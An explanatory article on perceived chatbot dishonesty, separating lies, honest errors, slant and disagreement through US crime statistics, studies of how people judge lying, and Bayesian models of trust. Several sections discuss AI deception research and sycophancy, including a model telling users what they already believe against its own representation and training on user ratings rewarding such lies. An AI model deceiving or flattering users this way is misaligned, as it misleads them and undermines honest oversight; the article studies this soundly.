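# Perceived dishonesty when a model contradicts what its users believe

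## Lies, errors, slant and disagreement

Perceived dishonesty is the impression that a speaker is lying or biased, whether or not the impression is correct. Chatbots often give this impression when they contradict a user's firm beliefs. Sometimes the user has caught a real deception. In other cases the model has made an honest mistake, its answers favor one political side, or the user and the model disagree. These differences matter to developers measuring a model's honesty. They also matter for trust calibration, the match between how much people rely on a system's answers and how often those answers are right.

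In a hypothetical exchange in late 2026, a user tells a chatbot that violent crime in the United States rose in 2025 and asks why. When the chatbot replies that violent crime fell, citing an FBI estimate of 9.3% fewer offenses than in 2024, the user calls it a liar.

The chatbot's figures are correct. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) puts the violent crime rate at 327.6 offenses per 100,000 inhabitants, down from 362.9 the year before, the largest one-year drop since the bureau began making estimates in 1936. These numbers come from police agencies, so a doubtful user might suspect that victims had stopped calling the police. A separate government survey is based on people's own accounts of whether they have been victims of crime, so it includes offenses that nobody reported. In *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, Truman and Tapp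 (2026) used that survey to calculate that violent crime excluding simple assault fell by 25%, from 9.9 to 7.4 per 1,000 people aged 12 or older. With simple assault included, the rate fell from 28.7 to 25.7, which was not a statistically significant change.

Many people share the user's belief. When Gallup polled Americans about national crime in October 2025, just over half of Republicans said that it had risen over the past year, and Democrats were more likely to say so than they had been in 2024 (The Marshall Project, 2025). A person's prior is how probable they think a claim is before hearing the model's answer. The user in the example has a high prior on rising crime, and the chatbot's answer is uncongenial, meaning that it contradicts what the user already believes. A congenial answer agrees with what the user believes. Calling the chatbot a liar is a form of pushback, which is a reply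 that doubts, disputes or rejects what the model said, or insists on the user's own position.

### Four things behind one accusation

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes to get the listener to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives this as the traditional definition. Under this definition, a true statement can be a lie if the speaker thinks it is false, although experiments in Turri and Turri's *The Truth about Lying* suggest that ordinary speakers disagree. An error is a false statement that the speaker believes is true.

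A model is honest when it says what it represents as true, even if that is false, and accurate when what it says matches the facts. Everyday talk often doesn't distinguish the two. In *When liars are considered honest*, Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues separate "belief-speaking", the sincere expression of what one thinks, from "fact-speaking", the attempt to report how the world is. They use this distinction to explain why 75% of Republicans in an April 2018 poll called Donald Trump honest, although fact-checkers counted more than 30,000 false or misleading claims over his whole presidency. Someone who judges honesty by the facts may call a chatbot dishonest and mean only that it is wrong.

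If the chatbot in the example internally represented violent crime as rising and said the opposite to mislead the user, it would be deceiving the user, and the accusation would be correct. Researchers who worry about dangerous AI often use the word "deception" more narrowly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to accomplish some outcome. It distinguishes this from mistakes and from statements that a model knows to be false but makes without intent to deceive.

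A chatbot can be wrong without meaning to deceive, and the same crime statistics provide a real example. In 2023 the FBI published figures in which violent crime fell from 2021 to 2022, but its revised figures of September 2024 showed a rise, as FactCheck.org explained in *Crime Stats Still Show a Decline Since 2020* (2024). The Trump campaign put the change at a 2.1% fall before the revision and a 4.5% rise after it. A chatbot that reported a fall for 2022 in early 2024 was repeating the official figure at the time, and a user who objected turned out to be closer to the truth. It is hard to tell from police data how much closer, because a large part of the change came from a downward revision to 2021, when many departments had not yet moved to a new reporting system. The FBI now warns that its 2021 estimates are not comparable with those of other years. The victim survey does support the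 user, since its rate of violent crime excluding simple assault rose from 5.6 to 9.8 per 1,000 between 2021 and 2022. The Trump campaign accused the FBI of updating its data secretly, much as users suspect chatbots of dishonesty when they get facts wrong. Two outside experts, the crime analyst Jeff Asher and Adam Gelb of the Council on Criminal Justice, told FactCheck.org that they saw no evidence of dishonesty.

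Slant is a systematic tilt toward one political side in what a speaker says, stresses or leaves out. It is harder to identify because every sentence of a slanted answer can be true. For example, between 2020 and 2024 the violent crime rate in US police records fell from 3.8 to 3.7 per 1,000 residents, while the rate in the victim survey rose from 5.6 to 8.9 per 1,000 people aged 12 or older. (The survey figure of 9.9 for 2024 quoted earlier comes from a redesigned version of the survey.) *The Nation’s Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) presents the two series as complementary because the police series includes homicide and crimes against young children, while the survey includes crimes that victims did not report to police. A chatbot could answer with either series and say nothing false. A single answer therefore cannot establish slant, but the chatbot would be slanted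 if, over many questions, it picked whichever series suited one party. Perceived slant is the tilt that readers report, and they may report it where none exists or miss it where it does.

The remaining possibility is disagreement. In the exchange about 2025, the chatbot says that crime fell and may well represent it as having fallen. The fall is real, and the survey points the same way as the police data. The user's anger then rests on a false belief, but the user cannot tell this from the answer alone, because an honest correction and a skilful lie can use exactly the same words.

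### Where the contradiction comes from

A language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and its developer then trains it further to give answers that people or other models rate as good. If most of the writing reports falling crime, the model will tend to report it too. The training text stops at a cut-off date, which Smith and colleagues mention as an ordinary cause of false answers. The FBI released its 2025 figures in August 2026. A model whose training text ended the previous winter could have learned of the 2024 decline from news such as AP's *Violent crime in the US dropped 4.5% last year, FBI data shows* (2025), and extrapolated the trend without the 2025 figures. A model whose text ended in early 2024 would have only the unrevised figure for 2022. Web search helps if the model uses it and finds the newer page.

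Two models with the same information can contradict their users at quite different rates because their developers' guidelines differ. A developer may want its model to correct false premises, prefer official statistics, or leave contested questions open. Training can also produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user believes or wants to hear.

One workable definition is that a model "represents" a claim as true if it gives the same answer whenever someone asks plainly, in different wordings, with nothing in the conversation pulling toward another answer. This doesn't require the model to have beliefs the way a person does. Ren and colleagues built *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) on this idea. They first put a model in a situation that gives it an incentive to lie, then ask about the same proposition three times without the pressure and compare the answers. If the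 unpressured answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge, they record "no belief" and count the model as neither honest nor lying.

One difficulty, according to Smith and colleagues, is that a prompt may change what the model represents instead of leading it to hide what it represents. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They concluded that being told it was Qwen had probably changed Gemini's beliefs about its identity. The same can presumably happen with crime rates. If a user insists for ten minutes that crime rose, the model's representation might change, and its eventual agreement would then be honest, though wrong. A model's representations are therefore best understood as specific to a given point in a conversation.

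### The grid of cases

Four things can agree or differ: what the model represents as true, what it says, what is true, and what the user believes. If the user believes that violent crime rose, the other three can combine in eight ways on that yes-or-no claim. The model contradicts the user in the four combinations where it says that violent crime did not rise.

| Case | Model represents | Model says | Truth | User believes |
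|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | fell | fell | fell | rose |
| Honest and wrong | fell | fell | rose | rose |
| Dishonest and wrong | rose | fell | rose | rose |
| Dishonest but right by accident | rose | fell | fell | rose |
| Sycophantic lie | fell | rose | usually fell | rose |

The combinations missing from the table are those in which the model honestly agrees with the user, rightly or wrongly.

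When the model is honest and right, the user is wrong about crime and wrong to think the model lied. When the model is honest but wrong, the user is right about crime but still wrong to think it lied. This case is the most likely to strengthen that false belief, because the user looks up the figures, finds that the model had them wrong, and takes the error as proof of a lie. The user is right about both crime and the model's dishonesty only when the model is dishonest and wrong.

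Philosophers have long used the accidental case, contrived as it sounds, to test definitions of lying. In the version Turri and Turri gave participants, federal agents ask Jacob where Mary is. Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house, so he sends the agents to the grocery store, where she actually is. A chatbot in Jacob's position would pass any fact-check, but a user who called it a liar would be right about the chatbot, despite being wrong about crime.

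Checking the facts therefore shows whether the model was accurate, but not whether it was honest. In both of the table's dishonest cases where the model contradicts the user, its internal representation matches the user's belief. To lie in this way, a model would have to talk the user out of a view that it shares. An instruction from the company that runs the chatbot or a political tilt acquired in training could cause that, but a tendency to please the user could not.

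"Dishonest" in the table means only that what the model says differs from what it represents internally. A lie also requires an aim to make the listener believe the statement. Fiction and role-play lack that aim, as does an essay a user has asked the model to write for the opposing side.

### The lie that nobody reports

In the sycophantic lie, the model represents crime as having fallen but tells the user that it rose. The user has no reason to object because the answer matches what they already believe. The statement is dishonest and usually also false, though it can happen to be true if the model's representation was mistaken.

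Whether "lie" is strictly the right word depends on how the behavior arises. Smith and colleagues distinguish tactical deception, in which the deceiver acts because of the effect on someone else's mind, from conditioned deception, which is closer to a habit. Their example of conditioned deception is a dog that has learned that whining at the door leads to time in the garden, so it whines as if it needed the toilet. A model rewarded in training for agreeing may resemble the dog. Its answer would still be dishonest by the grid's definition, and the user would be no better informed.

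Complaints from users can thus both overcount and undercount dishonesty. In a hypothetical example, two chatbots each answer 1,000 users who hold firm beliefs, and each chatbot internally represents 400 of those beliefs as false. Half of the users who are contradicted complain that the chatbot lied. The first chatbot contradicts all 400 users, so it receives 200 complaints without making a dishonest statement. The second contradicts only 100 and gives way to the other 300, so it receives 50 complaints but makes 300 dishonest statements. A developer who went by complaints would prefer the second chatbot, and training models to reduce complaints might well produce it. Dishonest contradictions can also go unnoticed when the user has no firm belief and accepts what the model says.

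Complaints also depend on who is asking. Two groups have polarized priors when one thinks a claim very likely and the other thinks it very unlikely. Gallup's polls record yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities, but they give a fair idea of how polarized a claim can be. Gallup's *Smaller Majorities Say Crime In U.S. Is Serious, Increasing* reports that in October 2024, 90% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said crime had risen nationally over the past year, the widest gap since the question was first asked in 1989. *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* (Asher, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the figures were 35% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats, and that the party out of power was more likely to perceive a rise in all but 5 of the 32 years surveyed. Given equal numbers of users from each party, a chatbot that said "crime fell" in both years would have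 contradicted about three times as many Republicans as Democrats in 2024, and more Democrats than Republicans in 2026. If contradicted users in both parties complained at the same rate, the chatbot would have seemed biased against Republicans in 2024 and against Democrats in 2026, even though it was equally honest in both years.

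## How people decide that someone is lying

A user who calls a chatbot a liar may mean that its answer is false, that the chatbot disbelieves its own answer, or both. Researchers have tried to find out which of these matters to ordinary speakers, mostly by giving them short stories and asking whether a character lied. The most useful stories are those in which the character is mistaken about the facts, such as one in which Jacob tries to mislead federal agents and accidentally tells them the truth.

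Turri and Turri also gave some participants the opposite case, an honest mistake. Jacob tells the agents that Mary is at her brother's house, which he believes, but he is wrong. Only 8% of participants said he was lying, compared with 78% when he meant to deceive and happened to be right. By that standard, people should rarely call a chatbot a liar for its errors. However, participants were told what Jacob believed, while a chatbot's users aren't told what the model represents as true.

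### Does a lie have to be false?

Turri and Turri doubted that the 78% result shows that a true statement can be a lie, because a person who answers "yes, he lied" may only be condemning Jacob's intentions or describing events as Jacob sees them. When they asked a new group to choose between "actually did lie" and "only thinks he lied", just 10% said that Jacob did lie.

*Lying, Fast and Slow*, by Turri and Turri, followed this up with five experiments. In one of their stories, Samantha's boss asks where her co-worker Allen is. She thinks he is taking an extra coffee break, but says he is meeting a client. In one version Allen is on a break, and in the other he really is meeting a client. In another story, Karen thinks her children swam in a neighbor's pool while he was away, but tells the neighbor they didn't. Four of the experiments measured how often people called such statements lies.

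| Task | People | Called a lie when false | Called a lie when true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge as quickly as possible | 47 | 90% | 59% |
| Think for at least 30 seconds, and perhaps justify the answer | 125 | 94% | 58% |
| Choose between "lied" and "didn't lie" | 85 | 95% | 67% |
| Choose between "thinks she lied and did actually lie" and "thinks she lied but did not actually lie" | 84 | 95% | 26% |
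| Describe the statement in one word | 103 | 58% | 20% |

In one experiment, 85 people chose between "lied" and "didn't lie", and 84 others got the longer options. In the speeded task, people took longer to judge true statements (about 1.5 seconds) than false ones (about 1.3 seconds).

The remaining experiment tested the reverse inference, from whether someone is lying to whether their statement is true. Turri and Turri told 123 people that Samantha was "lying", "not lying" or "replying" when she said that Allen was in the board room, and asked whether they agreed that he was there. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 2.3 if she was "lying", 5.9 if she was "not lying" and 5.4 if she was "replying". An accusation of lying is therefore also a claim about the facts. Someone who hears that a chatbot lied when it said crime fell will probably conclude that crime rose.

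Turri and Turri favor a fairly modest reading of these results, that the typical lie is false but some lies are true. Falsity may be central to lying in the way that people think of flight as central to being a bird, even though they count penguins as birds. Turri and Turri also leave open the bolder view that a lie must be false. Support for that view comes largely from the 26% in the table and the earlier 10% for Jacob.

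A three-experiment reply in *Synthese* (2023) challenged the 26% figure and argued that people had misread the long answer options. For anyone who thinks a lie only requires disbelief, Karen cannot think she lied without having lied, so the option "thinks she lied but did not actually lie" makes no sense if read literally. Such a person might still choose it to record that Karen's statement turned out to be true. An earlier experiment with similar options had already given some reason to suspect a misreading. It described a man who makes a promise and then breaks it, and most participants said that he had tried but failed to make a promise, although he plainly made one.

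For the reply, 300 people first answered the plain question of whether Karen lied. Half were told to answer from their own perspective, using every fact in the story. In both halves, 73% said that she lied, so the instruction made no difference. If people had otherwise been answering from Karen's point of view, the instruction should have lowered that figure.

In the next experiment, half of the 600 participants got the disputed options and half got the plain ones. All participants then said how they, or a researcher, would classify the answer they had just given. Of those who had chosen "did not actually lie", 58% classified their answer as meaning that Karen *did* lie. Participants who got the plain options classified their answers consistently more than 90% of the time. In the last experiment, 150 people chose whether Karen lied even though her statement was true or did not lie because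 it was true, and 82% said that she lied.

The reply refutes the claim that a lie must be false, since most people call a deceptive statement a lie even when it turns out true. The results that strongly suggested otherwise, including the 26% for Karen and the 10% for Jacob, came from unusual answer options, and many participants misunderstood the ones about Karen. When other researchers added to Jacob's options that his statement turned out to be true, 81% said that he lied. Most of the results in the table still hold, though. With a plain question, making the statement false raised lie judgments from around 60% to over 90%. Confusing options can't explain that, or the one-word descriptions, where participants weren't offered the word "lie". The reply accepts that the typical lie may well be false. So most people call a statement a lie only if the speaker disbelieves it, and they are more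 likely to do so if it is also false.

People also call some statements lies when they are literally true but meant to mislead. In an example from Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer (2021), Sally secretly smokes, and her husband finds an empty cigarette pack in the trash. She tells him that Evelyn, who smokes, visited yesterday. Participants judged ten of fourteen misleading statements to be lies, and their ratings closely tracked how committed the speaker seemed to what the statement implied. A chatbot that answered a question about crime with only the data series that suited one party might also be accused of lying, even if every sentence in its answer were true.

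### Partisans and the same lie

People who agree on what lying is might still judge the opposing political party more harshly. Reins and Wiegmann tested this in *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies*, using two preregistered experiments with 1,040 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant read six stories in which a fictional politician deceives an interviewer. Some read about a Democrat and others about a Republican. The politician either stated a falsehood outright or implied one while saying something literally true, and participants rated whether this was a lie.

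Partisanship had little effect on whether participants judged that a politician had lied. In the first experiment (400 people), participants were slightly more lenient toward their own side when the politician only implied the falsehood, but the gap for outright lies was not statistically significant. In the second (640 people), both gaps were statistically significant but small. Members of each party still tended to agree that deceptive politicians from their own party had lied.

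In the second experiment, participants also predicted how other Democrats and Republicans would answer, and they overestimated the bias of both parties, including their own. Democrats predicted that Republicans' ratings of implied falsehoods would differ by about 2.4 standard deviations depending on the politician's party, and Republicans predicted a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations for Democrats.

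These small effects seem hard to reconcile with how freely partisans accuse each other. In *Seeing lies and laying blame*, a survey of 2,036 US adults, Republicans and Democrats broadly agreed that disinformation is dangerous but fundamentally disagreed about who is responsible for it.

The materials of the experiments suggest an explanation. Reins and Wiegmann presented the claim in their stories as false and the politician as a deceiver. They chose neutral topics such as unemployment and taxes, partly to keep participants' prior beliefs from affecting the answers. The stories about Samantha and Karen also state explicitly what the speaker "thinks" and what is the case "in fact". Participants only had to decide whether the word "lie" fitted. Outside an experiment, people first have to work out whether the claim is false and whether the speaker knows it, and they rely on what they already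 believe for both.

Partisans differ over whether a claim is false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. According to *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, people accept too much information that supports their political identity and too little that opposes it. Researchers disagree about whether they do so to protect that identity or because the two sides know different things. In *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why*, Galak and Critcher had to account for partisan bias in how readily people dismissed reports of politicians' falsehoods as fake news or assumed that the falsehoods were unintentional. After doing so, they still found that both Republicans and Democrats considered their own party's falsehoods more acceptable.

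Two people can agree on what a lie is and disagree about who is telling one. If a chatbot cites the FBI to say that violent crime fell in 2025, a user who is sure it rose will think the answer is false. If the user also assumes that a system able to quote the FBI knows the real figures, the answer will seem like a lie. A second user who defines lying the same way but believes that crime fell will think the answer is accurate. The first user's reasoning is reasonable but starts from a mistaken belief. The next section gives a formal account of how such a contradiction lowers trust.

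This explanation fits the evidence, but Reins and Wiegmann did not test it. They also raise the possibility that bias would have been stronger on subjects like abortion or immigration, or with real politicians such as Trump and Biden. Both explanations may be partly right.

### When suspicion comes first

People can also reason in the other direction, from the speaker's intent to whether a claim is true. *The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think qualifies as true* (Handley-Miner, Pope and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies in which 1,181 people saw a series of claims, each next to the truth about it, and were asked whether they would call the claim true or false. One study used news reports about scientific findings on politically charged topics such as gun violence. According to the paper's supplement, the same report could appear under the name of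 a Republican-leaning outlet such as Fox News or Breitbart, a Democratic-leaning one such as MSNBC or the *New York Times*, or simply "a news outlet". The other study used everyday claims, such as the price of a pair of headphones, and told participants whether the source wanted to inform or to deceive.

Across 16,248 judgments, people called a claim false more often when they thought its source meant to deceive, even though they could see exactly how accurate the claim was. The study that stated the source's intent gives better evidence of this than outlet names alone would, because people may dislike Fox News or MSNBC for reasons other than suspected deceit.

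People were also more willing to call a claim true if they took it for an approximation. Neuroscience News' *Intentions Matter* reports an example from Liane Young, one of the researchers. If 114 people attended an event, a source that says 100 may seem truthful because 100 sounds like an estimate, while a source that says 109 does not. If a chatbot rounded the FBI's figure of a 9.3% fall in violent crime to "about 10%", a trusting user could accept it as a fair estimate, while a suspicious one might think it false and feel their suspicion confirmed.

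### Sincere, accurate or just wrong

These experiments concern single statements. When people judge whether a *speaker* is honest, they have more choice about what to count. Lewandowsky and colleagues distinguish belief-speaking from fact-speaking, so honesty can mean either sincerity or accuracy. A politician who falsely says that vaccines cause autism, and believes it, can be honest by the first standard but not by the second.

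The sincerity standard fits the experiments on lying, in which people forgave Jacob's honest mistake. It is also prominent in American politics. Lewandowsky and colleagues analyzed four million tweets that members of Congress posted between 2011 and 2022, scoring each by how close its meaning was to words such as "feel" and "guess" (belief-speaking) or to words such as "evidence" and "evaluate". Both styles became more common in both parties after the 2016 election. Among Republicans, a 10% increase in belief-speaking was associated with a 12.8-point drop, on a 100-point scale, in the quality of the news sources they linked to. There was no such association among Democrats. The tweets don't show how voters judge politicians, and Lewandowsky and colleagues leave open whether people accept falsehoods because they value sincerity or for some other reason.

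A chatbot probably gains little from the sincerity standard, because it usually answers with figures and sources, and many users have no reason to think it has convictions. If so, a false statement may damage a chatbot's reputation for honesty more than that of a politician whom voters consider authentic.

Some people may also call a chatbot a liar more out of loyalty than belief. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite a similar case, an experiment in which people were asked whether a photograph of Trump's inauguration or one of Obama's showed the larger crowd. Among highly educated Trump supporters, 26% picked Trump's, which was visibly emptier. But false beliefs about the 2020 election persisted even under conditions that reduce answers given out of loyalty, so it would be a mistake to dismiss most accusations as insincere.

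People react badly to someone they think is wrong, even when they don't suspect a lie. *The difference between 'agree to disagree' and 'you're wrong'* (Molnar and Loewenstein, 2026) describes four studies with just over 2,000 US adults. In one, participants saw a hypothetical social media post that opposed their view on a subject such as climate change or policing. The more confident they were that the person who wrote it was wrong, the more disturbed they felt and the more inclined they were to avoid, distrust or block that person. Confidence that the person's belief was merely different did not predict avoidance. In another study, all participants read the same basic facts about, for example, a neighbor who believes that a politician is corrupt. They were more disturbed when the researchers called the neighbor's belief "incorrect" than when they called it "different".

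Crime rates are a matter of fact, so a chatbot that contradicts a user about them is likely to cause the more disturbing kind of disagreement. Molnar and Loewenstein suggest that people who are convinced someone is wrong may conclude that the person is biased or irrational, because they take their own view to be objective. That would help explain accusations of slant in particular. But their studies measured distress and distrust, not whether anyone suspected a lie. Setionago (2026) points out in *People are far more disturbed by someone who is “wrong”* that the studies also relied on recalled or imagined disagreements and on what people said they felt.

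### When the speaker is a machine

All of these speakers were people or news outlets. Users might refuse to say that a machine lies, because they think it has no beliefs to contradict. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested this with 399 Americans and analyzed the answers of the 333 who passed his checks. They read about Ken, the receptionist at a London hotel, described as either an experienced employee or an advanced robot able to make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be interrupted, so he says she is not in the hotel. In one version she is in her office, and in the other she has just left to run errands without Ken's knowledge.

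When the statement was false, 92% said Ken lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said the human lied and 64% said the robot did, but this difference was not statistically significant. As with Samantha and Karen, a majority saw a lie in both cases, and the majority was larger when the statement was false.

Kneer also asked whether Ken intended to deceive the guest. In every version, roughly three quarters or more of participants said yes, but when the statement happened to be true, they were less willing to attribute this intention to the robot than to the human. They blamed the robot about as much as the human.

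This makes it unlikely that users avoid calling chatbots liars because the idea seems absurd to them. It doesn't show that they would attribute beliefs and intentions to a chatbot without prompting. Kneer told participants what the robot "thinks", just as the stories about politicians made clear who was deceiving whom. Whether people attribute mental states to an AI system also depends on the context. In other research that Kneer mentions, people accepted that an AI system had made art but would not say that it wanted to make a painting.

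People may mind some other kinds of deception by a robot more than lying. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes an experiment in which 498 people each read about one of three kinds: lying, hiding an ability, or seeming to have an ability the robot lacks. Participants rated hiding an ability as the most deceptive and approved of it least.

Chatbot users seem to use words like "deceptive" loosely, or at least to accept a loose use when researchers offer it. Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in the United Kingdom and the United States, and interviewed 12 of them, for *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*. They studied what they call banal deception, in which a system's false or misleading output gives people false beliefs without the system aiming to deceive them. Most of what they count as deception would be error in the sense used here.

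The most common complaint, reported by 54% of respondents, was that answers were too simple. Outdated information was a problem for 42%, as it is when a chatbot repeats crime figures the FBI has since revised. About half had received such answers when asking about research. Few concluded that ChatGPT was useless, as 54% kept using it as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped.

These percentages cannot show how often users feel deceived, because Zhan and colleagues selected only people who said they had received deceptive answers. They also supplied the categories, from "oversimplified" to "fabricated". A respondent who ticked "outdated" may never have thought of the answer as deception before seeing the word in the survey. Unprompted complaints in real conversations are better evidence on that point.

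Kneer's participants could only say how much blame Ken deserved, whereas Zhan and colleagues asked their survey respondents who was responsible for ChatGPT's misleading output. Its designers or creators were named by 50%, ChatGPT itself by 21% and the users by 10%. Someone who says that a chatbot lied may therefore mean that the company made it say something false. The company's intentions would then matter as much as what the model represents as true, and a user who distrusts the company could accuse a model of lying even when it is being honest.

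## Why a source that contradicts a firm belief loses trust

When a chatbot tells a user that violent crime fell and the user is sure that it rose, the user can become less sure about crime, less sure about the chatbot, or both. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, can be used to work out how much to doubt each. The user lists the kinds of source the chatbot might be. For each kind, the user multiplies how likely it seemed beforehand by how likely such a source would be to give this answer. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the revised probabilities, which add up to 1.

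### A worked example

Suppose two users, A and B, both think there is a 70% chance that a source is honest and competent, in which case it is right 90% of the time. They think there is a 20% chance that it is honest but no better than a coin flip, and a 10% chance that it is slanted and denies every claim that suits one party, whether or not the claim is true. The source then denies that violent crime rose, a claim that suits that party. Before the denial, user A thought there was a 90% chance that violent crime had risen, and user B thought there was a 10% chance.

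A expects a competent source to deny the claim with probability 0.18, because the claim could be true and the source wrong (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), or the claim could be false and the source right (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). A coin-flipping source would deny it with probability 0.5, and a slanted source would be certain to deny it. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities for each kind of source gives 0.126, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 0.326, gives A's new probabilities, which are about 0.39 for competent, 0.31 for coin-flipping and 0.31 for slanted. B thinks the claim is probably false, so B expects a competent source to deny it with probability 0.82. The same arithmetic then gives B about 0.74, 0.13 and 0.13.

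The table continues the example with further denials. Each concerns a separate claim that suits the same party. A again gives each claim a probability of 0.9, and B gives it 0.1.

| | Competent and honest | Honest but a coin flip | Slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both users at the start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A after one denial | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| A after two | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| A after three | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
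| B after one denial | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| B after two | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

A and B heard the same denial and reasoned by the same rule, but A's trust nearly halved while B's rose slightly. At that point, A considers incompetence and slant equally likely. A second denial makes slant the more likely explanation, because a source that guesses would agree with A half the time and a slanted one never would. So when a source repeatedly contradicts A in the same direction, A moves from thinking it is mistaken toward thinking it is slanted, even if it is honest. If A is wrong about both claims, a competent and honest source would deny both with a probability of 0.81, and A would conclude that it was probably slanted.

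Each contradiction lowers A's trust in the source, which makes the next correction less effective. The first denial also lowers A's belief about crime from 0.9 to about 0.75, but the second lowers A's belief in the second claim only from 0.9 to about 0.85.

A slanted source may believe its own denials, so it isn't necessarily lying. To conclude that it is lying, A also has to assume that the source knows its denials are false.

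The calculation treats A's beliefs as independent. But people often get their political beliefs from the same few places, so those beliefs can be wrong together. If A realized that the first two claims had to be either both true or both false, the probability of "slanted" after two denials would be 0.47 instead of 0.58, and that of "competent and honest" would be 0.30 instead of 0.13. A user who overlooks this shared origin will blame the source too much.

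A single agreement would also change the result a great deal. If the source had denied the first claim but confirmed the second, A could rule out a source that always denies, and trust would be 0.67. A source that is slanted only most of the time would be harder to rule out.

### The incentive to report what people expect

A news outlet whose readers reason like A has an incentive not to contradict them. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models what would happen if readers cared only about the truth and outlets cared only about profit, which depends on a reputation for accuracy.

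In their theory, the world is in one of two states, and readers think one of them more likely. A high-quality outlet knows the true state and reports it. An ordinary outlet has information that is right more often than not, and can report whatever it likes. Readers can't observe an outlet's quality, so they judge it by its reports. Because ordinary outlets have worse information, readers expect them to contradict a well-founded belief more often than high-quality outlets do. Readers therefore lower their estimate of an outlet's quality when it contradicts such a belief.

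If readers never learn the truth, an ordinary outlet can protect its reputation only by making its reports resemble those of a high-quality one. Readers who are 80% sure of one state expect a high-quality outlet to report that state 80% of the time, but an honest ordinary outlet with 90% accurate information to report it only 74% of the time. To close the gap, the ordinary outlet has to misreport some of the information that contradicts what its readers believe. By Gentzkow and Shapiro's formula, it misreports about 23% of that information in this case, and about 5% if readers are only 60% sure. The distortion can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets, because readers would pay more for honest reports.

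An ordinary outlet that reports the opposite of what its information indicates is lying to please its audience. A chatbot could learn to do the same without anyone intending it, for instance if its developer trained it on users' ratings.

The incentive to distort weakens when readers can check what an outlet reports. If they are certain to learn the truth afterward, every outlet in the theory reports honestly. If they only might learn it, distortion shrinks as the chance grows, and disappears above a certain point. Gentzkow and Shapiro point to weather forecasts, which are very reliable and which anyone can check the next day. When forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. Gentzkow and Shapiro also analyzed football predictions by *New York Times* sports editors from 1994 to 2000 and found no overall favoritism toward New York's two teams. The editors picked the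 Giants more often than average and the Jets less often. Neither case involves political beliefs, so this evidence supports the role of checking more than the theory's account of political news.

An experiment with chatbots also suggests that trust depends on whether people can check the answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. They followed the chatbot 67% of the time if it had been consistently right and 21% of the time if it had been consistently wrong. Without this feedback, the consistently wrong chatbots persuaded people 48% of the time and the consistently right ones 38%. People can therefore talk to a chatbot repeatedly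 without learning whether it is reliable. The questions weren't political, so the experiment can't show how people treat a chatbot that contradicts their politics.

A mixed audience can also keep an outlet honest. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory, an outlet with equal numbers of readers on each side has to report honestly, because a distortion that impressed one side would hurt its reputation at least as much with the other. If each side has its own outlet, the two may distort the news in opposite directions. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer resembles the outlet with mixed readers, while one that adapts to each user's politics resembles a separate outlet for each person.

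Users may trust an adaptive chatbot and become less accurate as a result. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who starts undecided between a true and a false claim and updates perfectly by Bayes' rule, but assumes the chatbot is impartial. When the chatbot always chose the reply that best supported what the user had just said, about half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. With an impartial chatbot, almost none did. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not remove it, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Simulated users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic were also less vulnerable, but could still be misled.

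### Using one's own judgment as the yardstick

User A's distrust came from two or three contradictions, which leaves open whether longer experience would correct it. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) examines what happens over a very long series of questions when people never learn the true answers. In this theory, people estimate a source's accuracy by comparing its reports with their own reasoning, which includes introspection and personal experience. They know their reasoning is imprecise, but the key assumption is that they believe it is free of political bias when it may not be.

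The theory defines a source's accuracy as the correlation between its reports and the truth. Bias is the correlation between its reports and the conservative position on each question, after allowing for any link between that position and the truth. A positive bias is a tilt to the right and a negative one a tilt to the left. The same two numbers describe a person's own reasoning. If people know how accurate their reasoning is, then in the long run:

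trust = source's accuracy + (person's bias × source's bias) ÷ person's accuracy

Trust here means the person's estimate of the source's accuracy. The table applies the theory to three hypothetical sources and a conservative whose reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1.

| Source | True accuracy | Accuracy as the person sees it | True bias | Bias as the person sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
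| Neutral | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Leans right | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Leans left | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.60 | −0.75 |

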